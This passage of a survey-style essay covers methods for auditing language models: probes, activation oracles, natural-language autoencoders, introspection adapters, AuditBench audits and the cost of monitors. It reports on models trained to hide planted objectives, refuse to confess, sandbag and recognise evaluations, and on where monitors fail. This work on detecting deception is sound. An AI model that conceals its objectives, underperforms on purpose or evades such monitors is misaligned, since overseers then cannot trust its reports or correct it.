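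Training can close the gap. Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations, and it correctly classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 sham trials, even though the directions tested were not in its training data. Fonseca Rivera and Africa had already shown in *Steering Awareness* (2025) that such training works. So the model's earlier failure was not due to a lack of information.

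*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) tracked the gap between probe and report over the course of a model's training. The study used OLMo 3 32B, whose developers have published copies from many stages. The researchers altered the model's activations on one of nine numbered sentences as it read them, then asked it for that sentence's number. A probe did the same task using the activations at the token just before the model's answer.

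| Model and place of the alteration | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens, layer 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Finished base model, layer 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Finished base model, layer 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

The probe could find the altered sentence long before the model could report it. In the last two rows, the same finished model looks good or poor at self-report depending on which layer the researchers altered. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model answered without any examples.

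Rubin and colleagues also tried the probe on the model before training, when its weights were random. The probe found the altered sentence 37% of the time, compared with 11% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. In a separate test on other networks with random weights, a probe still did better than chance 256 tokens after the end of the list.

A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so it can't be concealing what it knows. The alteration leaves a trace that passes from layer to layer. So when a probe finds something a model denies, an auditor can't tell from the probe alone whether the model is being evasive or doesn't know. In the earlier example of an evasive model and a candid one, a probe might detect the hint's influence in both, even though the candid model has no usable information to report.

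Other evidence suggests that models do sometimes fail to report information they could use. For trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald calculated which answer the models' middle layers favoured. In those layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection, but it fell in the last layers.

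Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found something similar in Gemma3-27B. They removed the activation direction associated with refusing requests, because they suspected training in refusal also teaches models to deny having internal states. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, while its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. Poor self-reports can therefore underestimate what a model could report, and an auditor who can alter the activations may get better reports.

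### Does detecting an alteration count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a correct report made with privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strongest sense. They also require second-order computation, meaning that the report comes from an internal state that represents something about another internal state. Simply using another state is too weak a test, because every layer of a transformer uses the output of earlier layers, even when the model is classifying a film review as positive, and nobody would call that introspection.

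They draw a comparison with computer programs, where an ordinary program uses the values in its memory and a "reflective" program can also get descriptions of those values and act on them. They also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get unusually large. The rule might be right nearly every time, but it would work more like a smoke alarm than like a person examining their own thoughts.

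Singh and colleagues suggest three kinds of evidence that an internal signal means "my processing is abnormal." The signal should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should also use it elsewhere, for example to express doubt about its answer. And the signal should follow the alteration itself, so it should be absent when activations are large for ordinary reasons and present when an alteration leaves their size unchanged. They don't claim that this evidence would settle the question, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another.

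Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count detecting an anomaly as introspection rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change, doesn't rely on text the model has already written, and isn't just the injected concept turning directly into a word. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens in three open-weight models and asked for its position, or "none". On average, the models located 44% to 66% of the injections, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Random vectors of the same size gave results below chance, so sensitivity to size alone can't explain the success. However, the researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best.

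They then looked for the heads responsible, which are the units that make up the model's attention modules. Each model has roughly 800 to 1,200 heads. A group of 32 in the middle layers affected whether the model reported a position at all, and one or two in a later layer affected which position it gave. When the researchers injected a concept at one token but made the later heads attend to another, the models tended to report the wrong token, though less consistently in Gemma.

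Macar and colleagues had earlier found a similar mechanism in Gemma3-27B. By default, one set of internal features pushes the model to answer that it detects nothing. Injecting a concept activates other features that suppress this default, and different concepts activate different features. This is more elaborate than a smoke alarm, but it doesn't show that any of these features represents the model's own state. A collection of alarms, each tuned to a different disturbance, could work the same way.

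The dispute matters to an auditor mainly for predicting where self-reports will work. A model with a general ability to inspect its own states might also detect that the professor's opinion had influenced it, but one with only a set of detectors for unusual activations might not, because a hint in the prompt affects activations in ordinary ways.

### Where the labels come from

The main objection to probes is that somebody has to supply the labels. If the labels come from the model's own reports, the probe depends on the same reports it is supposed to check. Goldman raised this calibration problem for brain scanners.

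How serious this is depends on the kind of errors in the reports. If a model's reports were right 80% of the time and the errors were random, a probe trained on them could be more accurate than the reports, because random errors tend to cancel out over many examples. Systematic errors don't cancel out, so if a model denies the hint's influence whenever the hint is improper, a probe trained on its reports would learn to deny it in those cases too. And if a model always gives the same answer, as Qwen2.5-7B nearly did, every example has the same label and the probe can't learn to tell cases apart.

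Answer keys and counterfactual reruns avoid the problem, but they label the model's behaviour, not the internal state behind it, which an auditor may want to know about. A probe that predicts correct answers might be detecting confidence, stored knowledge or a familiar topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probe kept much of its accuracy on factual questions, so familiarity probably accounts for a good part of that accuracy. This matters if an auditor wants to say that the model knew it was wrong, but not if the auditor only wants to predict mistakes.

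Planted states help more, because the researchers choose the state themselves. An injection gives a perfect label for the question "Did someone alter these activations?", which removes the calibration problem. Some of the problem remains for the question "Is the model thinking about bread?", because, as Lindsey acknowledges, a concept vector may carry other meanings for the model besides the intended one. The vector comes from text about bread, so the researchers know for certain only which text produced it.

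A probe trained on injected states may also fail on natural ones, because injections are unlike anything in ordinary use and even small changes can make a probe fail. In networks with random weights, Rubin and colleagues tested trained probes on new lists of sentences. The probes found the altered sentence 21% to 29% of the time, but when the researchers removed the numbering from the same lists, accuracy fell to 11% or 12%, about chance.

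A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a harder case. An auditor could train a probe on two sets of prompts, one that announces a test and one that describes real use. These labels don't depend on self-report, but they record what the prompt claims, which the model might not believe. The probe might also just learn the wording of the announcements.

The auditor could then try the probe on tests that are obvious but unannounced, and could strengthen or suppress the direction the probe found to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Ashuach and colleagues propose this kind of experiment to find out whether the signal their own probes detect affects the model's answers. If the direction passed both checks, the auditor would have good reason to treat it as a suspicion of being tested, whatever the model said. Neither check is possible for a state that never affects behaviour, so the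 calibration problem remains for such states.

Probes also share a limitation with reruns, since an auditor can collect labels only for a question that someone has thought to ask.

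## Training models to put activations into words

An explainer model describes activations in words, so an auditor doesn't have to decide in advance which property to look for, or collect labels and train a new probe for each question.

The method works because a transformer represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, that has the same length at the input and in every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, that length is 4,096. An auditor can record a vector from one layer of the target and put it into the explainer's input, where a word's vector would normally go. The explainer then processes it as it would a word's vector, even though it doesn't correspond to a written word.

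Li and colleagues train explainers in four steps:

1. Take a vector from the target, for example one that is strongly active when the target reads "Tokyo", "NYC" or "Paris".
2. Get a reference description of it from an existing method, here "city names".
3. Ask the explainer what the vector means, with the vector itself in the middle of the question.
4. Adjust the explainer's weights so that the reference description becomes more probable.

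The measure of error in the last step is the one that developers use for ordinary language-model training:

loss = −log p(description | question, vector)

If the explainer gives the reference description a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and at 50% it is about 0.7.

This training does not change the target model's weights. When Li and colleagues write that a model explains itself, they mean that a copy of the target, after further training, explains the original. They acknowledge that this usage is loose.

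### Does a model explain itself best?

Li and colleagues gave explainers three tasks:

- describe what a vector represents;
- predict how the target's answer changes when someone replaces some of its activations with those from another prompt, which is called activation patching;
- predict how the target's answer changes when someone removes a hint from the prompt.

The main experiment on the first task used Llama-3.1-8B as the target. The explainers trained on features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into simpler parts. A language model had labeled each feature. The researchers tested the explainers on held-out features and on full activations, which no explainer had trained on.

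For features, a judge model compared each description with the feature's label. Full activations have no labels, so another model read the description and predicted where in a set of texts the vector would be active. The score was the correlation between those predictions and the vector's actual activity, multiplied by 100.

| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Held-back features | Full activations |
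|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | identical at the start | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.6% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.3% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned first | 21.5% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, not aligned | not measured | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Untrained copy of the target | identical | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The copy of the target beat Qwen3-8B and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, but not Llama-3-8B, which has the same design as the target and very similar training. On full activations, the scores of the copy and Llama-3-8B differ by 0.4 points, less than the margin of error. So an explainer can be a different model from the target, but its activations must be arranged like the target's.

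The 70-billion-weight model provides the best evidence for this. Its activations are lists of 8,192 numbers, so a matrix has to convert the target's vectors to that length. When the matrix started out random, the model scored 12.6 after explanation training. In a second version, the researchers first ran both models on the same texts and fitted the matrix to bring the target's activations as close as possible to the larger model's. This version differed only in the matrix's starting values, and it scored 33.8 after the same training.

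With Gemma-2-9B as the target, a version of Gemma further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 on held-out features, higher than a copy of the target (43.5) or Llama-3.1-8B (34.5). Li and colleagues think the instruction training helped more than the slight mismatch in activations hurt.

Unrelated models did reasonably well on the kind of vector they had trained on. Qwen was only six points behind on held-back features but more than 28 behind on full activations, where even an untrained copy of the target did better. The untrained copy's scores are slightly inflated because the researchers kept the best of five attempts. Qwen may have learned to translate features and little else. Training on full activations might have narrowed the gap, but Li and colleagues didn't try that.

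A copy of the target also needs fewer examples. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8% of the training data), the copy reached 71% of its final score on held-back features and 89% of its final score on full activations. Qwen reached 35% and 46% of its own final scores.

The labels were often wrong, and the explainers sometimes improved on them. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and found that only about 28 were plain mistakes by the explainer, while about 44 scored zero because of poor labels. One label described a feature as technical terms about computation, although the feature was active on phrases like "rather than". The explainer correctly described it as "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts".

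### What the patching task adds

In the activation patching task, the target reads a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and chooses from a short list of countries. The researchers replace the activations at one token, over a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the prompt, the location and the replacement vector, and has to predict whether the answer changes, and to what.

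When the target was Qwen3-8B, a copy of Qwen was exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. When the target was Llama, a copy of Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen scored 41.7%.

Li and colleagues also trained explainers without the replacement vector. The copy of Qwen still scored 59.9% and the copy of Llama 45.2%, so each copy did better without the vector than the other model did with it. So most of a copy's advantage in this task can't come from reading the vector. A copy probably gains more from sharing the target's knowledge and making the same choices, as in Binder and colleagues' experiments on self-prediction.

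### Introspection or a well-matched instrument?

Li and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of privileged access. On this view, the access works through similarity and is still privileged, because no model is more similar to the target than the target itself. An ability that depends on similarity should therefore be strongest in the target. Human introspection may work the same way. People can presumably put hunger into words because the parts of the brain that produce speech developed alongside the parts that register hunger, and we still call this introspection.

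The untrained copy's result supports this reading. The copy scored 43.3 on full activations, and training added only about six points, so the target's weights already contained much of the ability.

But an auditor who has those weights can train an explainer initialized from them, and the experiments with sibling models suggest that even an earlier release from the same developer may be enough. However we classify such an explainer, it is a serious alternative to asking the target because it uses the same mechanisms.

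The auditor chooses a vector from a finished run and gives it to the explainer. A model answering a question about itself has to find the relevant state without that help, and its training may have taught it to deny having such states.

### Asking questions about a vector

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers any question about a vector, not just what the vector represents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

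- questions about instructions the target had received, such as what tone it should take;
- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive;
- predicting the words just before or after the ones that produced the vectors.

Each oracle started as a copy of an ordinary chat model. The researchers used it on that model or on further-trained variants without retraining it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers also ask with the options reversed, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last.

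Instead of replacing a word's list of numbers, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues add the vector to the oracle's activations at a placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the target's vector, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so vectors from different layers have a similar effect.

The researchers tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models gave hints about a word (such as "moon") without saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. On another model, which followed instructions hidden in a code, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%.

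When a model isn't concealing information, asking it directly can work much better than using an oracle to read its activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues taught models facts about 100 invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, then recorded the activations for a prompt containing only a person's name. For the open-weight models, the oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions about the person correctly, while the models themselves answered more than 80% correctly. But the models' knowledge was fragile, and they did little better than chance when the questions were put in yes-or-no form.

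Oracles also often answer when their confidence is low, because nothing in their training teaches them to express doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes another problem, called text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the target's text from the vector and then answer from that text. Such an answer can be correct but add nothing to what a reader could work out from the transcript.

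### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activations

Oracles still need someone to ask the right question, and their training needs examples with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both requirements with a pair of models. The first reads a vector and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt vector, ĥ, close to the original, h:

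loss = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Both models start from the target's weights. At first the describing model wrote nonsense because it had never processed an activation in place of a word, so the researchers began by training both models on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. After the full training, the rebuilt vectors captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

Reading these descriptions helped explain a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. When one prompt mentioned vodka, the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word appeared, and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, and they later found such examples. It is hard to think of a question to an oracle that would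 have led them to this cause.

The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one description named a chronicle that doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred at several tokens than when they appeared once. An auditor can check claims about the text by reading it, but it is harder to check claims about what the target was thinking. The describing model might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

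The researchers tested this using Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being evaluated. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens' activations mentioned a test. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, they flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

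The researchers then strengthened a direction in the activations that they associated with being tested, and the descriptions mentioned tests more often. When they suppressed it, the descriptions mentioned tests less often. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic also tended to reduce the mentions. This is reasonable evidence that the descriptions track the model's suspicion that it is being tested, although they don't measure how strong the suspicion is. In an evaluation that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned the suspicion less often than the model openly wrote about it, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

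Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons not to simply ask a model whether it thought it was being tested. A model that rereads the whole transcript might notice clues it missed the first time, so its answer might describe a new conclusion. It might also answer dishonestly. They suggest that a description of a single activation is less open to both problems, but they haven't tested this by comparing such descriptions with answers to follow-up questions.

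### Training the audited model to report

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) came closer to improving self-report itself in *Introspection Adapters*. They trained hundreds of variants of one model, mainly Llama-3.3-70B, each to have a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that made all these variants describe their own behaviour when asked.

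To audit a new variant of the same model, the auditor attaches the adapter and asks about unusual behaviour, without extracting a vector. The audited model answers the question itself, with its weights slightly altered by the adapter.

Very small alterations were often enough. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer made the variants report their behaviours correctly 2.38 times as often. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the adapter mostly brings out knowledge the models already have, though they don't claim this is introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

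The adapters report many behaviours that the models don't have, usually ones from the adapters' own training data. The researchers applied one adapter to two models trained to underperform on purpose. It reported some form of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but also in 15.8% of answers when applied to comparable models that didn't underperform on purpose.

Adapters also work less well on behaviours that were already in the original model. The model reported a behaviour in 22% to 26% of answers when the researchers trained it in after making the adapter, but in 8% to 10% when the original model already had it. This matters because an unwanted behaviour may well be in the original model.

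### Audits of planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with ordinary conversation. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, and the stricter one penalised confessions directly. This produced 56 models.

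An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Plus automated writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Plus automated forced openings to replies | 51.6% |
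| Plus activation changes meant to increase honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering as an assistant. For user messages, it writes what a user might say next. A second model prepared many varied inputs for both. One target wrote messages in which the user said they worked at Anthropic, which led the investigator to the favouritism towards that company's researchers.

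The models rarely confessed, so conversation seldom succeeded that way. It worked best for behaviours that were visible in ordinary replies, such as flattery. The 35.5% figure therefore mostly reflects what can be learned by watching how a model behaves, and is weak evidence about self-report.

Tools that read or change activations had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by between three and four points. Activation oracles were among the best of these tools. Audits of one model that opposed AI regulation found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with conversation alone and in 14 with an oracle's help, but in 15 with automated text completion.

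Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of investigator an introspection adapter, and the investigator succeeded 59% of the time. They report 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best tool that reads or changes activations. The adapter's lead may be smaller than these figures suggest. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the training data of half their models, retrained those models and repeated their experiments. The 58.0% for text completion comes from the corrected models, whereas the adapter was probably tested on the original ones.

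### A model with a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and colleagues, presents a harder case. Its model was trained to seek high scores from a reward model, the automated system that scores answers during training. The training began with invented documents describing 52 odd biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on most of these biases and conceal why. Four human teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three identified it, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

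Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit with an AI investigator and a natural-language autoencoder. An investigation succeeded if it showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in the reward model. By using the autoencoder and talking to the model, investigators could succeed without seeing the training data, which had been crucial in earlier audits. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

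The result depended on the layer. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced terms related to reward models, while the output of one trained two-thirds of the way up mentioned particular odd habits but not the reason for them.

The describing model had also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the invented documents. Some descriptions named the fictional study, and these may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation. The researchers say that the training brought out what the audited model already knew. An auditor with the weights benefits either way, but the shared knowledge makes the autoencoder less clearly an independent check.

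An adapter produced a different result in a Llama version of the same model. Over 100 general questions, the model admitted 16 of the 52 preferences with the adapter and two without it, but it never said that it was trying to please a reward model. So the adapter revealed more symptoms, while the autoencoder helped investigators find the cause without significantly increasing the number of symptoms they found.

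### Why planted behaviours may be easy to read

Training a model on a narrow topic can change its activations in a way that is easy to detect. If thousands of examples concern risky investments, a small change that makes the model favor that subject will reduce the error on nearly all of them. Nothing in the data penalizes the same change on other subjects, so it can appear even when the model processes unrelated text. An auditor who has the model from before and after training can subtract the original activations from the new ones to see what training added.

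Karvonen, Chua and colleagues gave an oracle such differences for an innocuous prompt, and the oracle's output correctly identified one model as trained on risky financial advice. Ordinary chat made up half of that model's training data. They had added it to make the mark left by training less obvious, because earlier work by Julian Minder and colleagues had shown how easily such marks can be read. For the models with a secret word, ordinary chat made up 90% of the data.

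Ordinary development changes a model in many ways at once, so an unwanted behaviour may leave no such clear mark. Sheshadri and colleagues list this as a limitation of their models. Text completion may also benefit from narrow training. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, possibly because the models produced text close to those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and received the stricter training against confession, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 points.

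Planted behaviours also put self-report at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained the models not to confess. Before that training, all the models that had learned from documents often confessed, but most of those that had learned from conversations did not. Audits of this kind can therefore make tools that read activations look better, compared with asking the model, than they would on a model whose faults arose by accident.

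### Specific answers and general habits

Li and colleagues found their largest self-advantage in their hint task, where the explainer is given only an exam question with a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and no vector. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained the same two models on CHIVE's broader claims but found no self-advantage.

| Target | Explainer | Whole prediction correct | Score for change or no change |
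|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8% | 74.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 71.3 |

The difference probably arises because the hint task depends on the target's exact answer to one question. A copy of Qwen can simulate that answer, but Llama has to guess it. Simulating the answer also helps predict whether removing the hint would change it. If Qwen would have chosen B anyway, removing a hint that points to B changes nothing.

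CHIVE's claims are about how often a behaviour occurs over many responses, and Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a single forward pass is unlikely to contain such a rate. Many of the claims may also depend on habits that language models share, which an outside model can learn. CHIVE's predictors, including the outside model, also read a transcript that included the target's response, whereas neither explainer in the hint task saw the target's answer.

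The self-advantage was much smaller for Llama than for Qwen even within the hint task. Li and colleagues gave Llama a different hint, that B was the answer to a previous, unrelated question, and this may have made its reactions harder to predict. The variation also fits Karvonen, Ong and colleagues' suggestion that the effect is fragile.

It would be useful to test a close relative of Qwen3-8B as a third explainer in the hint task. If similarity produces the advantage, the relative should predict Qwen3-8B's answers almost as well as a copy does, just as Llama-3-8B matched Llama-3.1-8B in describing activations. Li and colleagues compared sibling models only on describing activations.

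## What each method costs

A probe or an explainer could be as accurate as self-report but still take too many resources to use. Auditors need computation, money, staff time, labelled examples and permission, and a method may need little of one but a lot of another. Counterfactual reruns need little staff time once software runs them, but they use a lot of computation. A probe uses almost no computation to run, but training it may require thousands of examples labelled by experts. A developer can also refuse permission to access a model's activations, even if the auditor offers to pay.

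The definition of introspection in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* counts only computation, not cost in general. A model on inefficient hardware may cost more to run than a simulation of it on better hardware, without using any more computation. So inefficient hardware can't give a model privileged access.

The paper also describes a model that would count as introspecting if it could work out its temperature from its own internal configuration and an outsider would need a computationally intensive probe to do the same. But the probes researchers usually train on activations take very little computation to run.

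### The computation for one conversation

Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Suppose it has 80 layers, each outputting 8,192 numbers per token, and an auditor has a question about a 2,000-token conversation.

| Method | Working | Operations |
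|---|---|---|
| Probe on one layer, using activations from the original run | 2 × 8,192 × 2,000 | 3.3 × 10⁷ |
| 100-token self-report, conversation still in memory | 100 tokens | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Replay | 2,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100-token self-report, conversation no longer in memory | 2,100 tokens | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Ten counterfactual edits, with 30 answers of 300 tokens each | 110,000 tokens | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

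The last row assumes the auditor processes each edited prompt once and reuses the result for all 30 answers. Processing the prompt again for every answer would bring the total to about 9.7 × 10¹⁶. The row also excludes the 30 answers to the original prompt, which would add a tenth.

The table omits the tokens in the question. A 50-token question would increase the computation for the self-report that needs less of it by half. The table also omits the computation for comparing each new token with all the earlier ones, which takes about 2.6 million operations per earlier token in this model (4 × 8,192 × 80). These comparisons add less than 4% at 2,000 tokens, but at about 53,000 tokens they take as many operations as applying the weights.

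Operation counts can also be misleading about time. A replay can take 20 times as many operations as a 100-token report and still finish first, because it processes all 2,000 tokens together.

A probe that runs on activations the model is already computing for its work needs by far the least compute of any method. The self-report that needs less compute takes about 400,000 times as many operations as the probe. Even a one-word answer to a 20-token question would take about 90,000 times as many operations as the probe.

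If nobody saved the activations, the probe loses its advantage in computation because the auditor has to replay the conversation first. While the conversation is still in memory, a replay takes as much computation as 20 self-reports, so the probe saves computation only if the auditor has more than 20 questions about that conversation. Once the conversation has left memory, a replay takes about as much computation as a first self-report.

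Privileged access is defined by comparing self-report only with methods that need no more computation. A replay followed by a probe just stays within the computation needed for a self-report that starts from scratch, but takes 20 times as much as one that uses the key-value cache. A model could therefore have privileged access while the cache exists and lose it when the software clears the cache, even though the accuracy of both the report and the probe stays the same.

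Saving activations avoids the replay but takes more storage. At two bytes per number, the outputs of all 80 layers for this conversation take about 2.6 gigabytes, compared with about 8 kilobytes for the tokens. Saving one layer takes only 33 megabytes, but the auditor has to choose the layer in advance.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured the time and space needed to save one layer's activations during a live run. In a Qwen model with about 7 billion weights, saving them caused no measurable delay when the model handled one request at a time and a 0.067% slowdown when it handled eight. The saved activations took up 4 to 41 MiB, depending on the length of the text. Each pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds, so a 100-token report would take about 2.6 seconds.

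Explainers take more computation than probes. If an explainer started as a copy of the target, each token it writes takes as much computation as a token from the target, and it may also need a replay. Describing many activations therefore takes a lot of computation. A natural-language autoencoder that wrote 100 tokens about every activation at one layer of this conversation would use about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, nearly twice as many as the ten counterfactual edits.

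### Probes and language-model monitors

Most published cost comparisons cover safety monitors, which flag harmful requests or answers. Some monitors are probes, and others are language models that read the text. A language-model monitor does much the same work as a model answering a question about a transcript, so these comparisons also give an idea of what self-report costs.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compares monitors for the answers of Qwen2.5-32B. The best text monitor, Qwen3Guard, has 4 billion weights and took about 760,000 times as many operations as a probe that reused Qwen2.5-32B's activations. At two operations per weight, the monitor needs about 8 billion operations per token and a probe on a layer of 5,120 numbers needs about 10,000, which gives nearly the same ratio.

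The text monitor was slightly more accurate than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.996 on complete answers compared with 0.971. When both had to flag harmful answers while the target was still writing, the monitor caught 95% of them and the probe caught 91%. The probe raised fewer false alarms, on 1.7% of safe answers compared with 5.8% for the monitor.

Guan and colleagues note that the saving in computation disappears if someone has to run a separate model to get the activations. Replaying an answer through the 32-billion-weight target takes about eight times as much computation as having the 4-billion-weight monitor read it. If an auditor arrives later and has only the transcript, a small language model may take less computation.

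Google has used probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as language-model monitors. Using a model as capable as the target to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service. The paper's chosen probe scored 2.64% on a combined measure of errors, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a monitor.

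The best results came from using the probe for clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. An auditor could use self-report in the same way, running a probe on every conversation and questioning the model only when the probe's result is unclear.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also found that probes needed several orders of magnitude less computation than language-model monitors, excluding training for both. Its largest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, had to process every conversation from the beginning because the monitoring prompt reformatted it. The paper suggests that keeping the original format and asking the question at the end could require less computation, but leaves open how this would affect accuracy. If the model that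 held the conversation answers the question, this is self-report with the conversation still in memory. In the worked example, it reduces computation by a factor of 21.

Questions and probes can also be combined. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, found that asking a model was a reasonable approach when computation was not limited, but that probes did substantially better with enough training data. When computation is available, they recommend giving the model a description of the monitoring task and probing the resulting activations instead of using the model's answer. This takes fewer labelled examples than an ordinary probe. In the worked example, a 50-token prompt would add 7 × 10¹² operations, half as many as the less computationally demanding self-report.

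All these monitors judge things like whether a request is dangerous, which a reader can often tell from the text. Answering questions about a model's own states would take about as much computation, but the monitors' accuracy could be very different.

### What an investigation costs in money

The cost of a counterfactual investigation includes devising the edits as well as running them. In CHIVE, an AI agent devises them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation at $1 to $2, using Claude Opus 4.6 at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written.

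Each investigation for the evaluation data cost about $1.90: $0.20 to find a behaviour to investigate, $0.96 to design and interpret the edits, and $0.75 to judge the resulting explanation five times. Investigations for the training data used fewer edits, 10 answers per prompt instead of 30, and one judgement instead of five, which reduced the cost to about $0.90 each, or $26,000 for 28,330 investigations. Using Qwen3.5-397B as the investigator also produced successful investigations, at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

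The agent rereads its growing record at every step, which adds up to about 470,000 tokens per investigation. The provider caches most of this text and charges a tenth of the normal price for reading it. Without the cache, the cost would be about $2.60 instead of $0.96.

These figures leave out the cost of running the target, because the researchers ran it on their own servers. If the target cost as much as Opus, the ten edits in the worked example would add about $2.70, for a total of roughly $4.60.

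At the same prices, a 100-token self-report about the 2,000-token conversation would cost about a third of a cent if the conversation is cached and about 1.25 cents if it isn't. A $1.90 investigation costs as much as roughly 540 cached reports or 150 uncached ones. The investigation also produces measurements, whereas hundreds of reports could all repeat the same mistake.

An auditor who already suspects the professor's hint doesn't need the agent. Thirty 300-token answers with the hint and thirty without it would cost about 50 cents, or under 10 cents if the model replied with only a letter. Most of the cost of an investigation therefore comes from finding out what to test. If a model could reliably name the cause, asking it first would save most of that money, but training models to do this has so far given mixed results.

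### How many experiments a claim needs

Thirty answers per prompt is a practical choice. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, work out the minimum number of experiments needed to establish a claim about how a network works. An experiment here might change something inside the network or only its input. The average number must be at least:

n ≥ log(1/α) / D*

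Here α is the accepted risk of asserting a false claim, and the logarithm is the natural one. With α at 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3. D* measures how much evidence one experiment gives, on average, against the most similar network for which the claim would be false. If the two networks are hard to tell apart, D* is small and the price is high. The full definition is:

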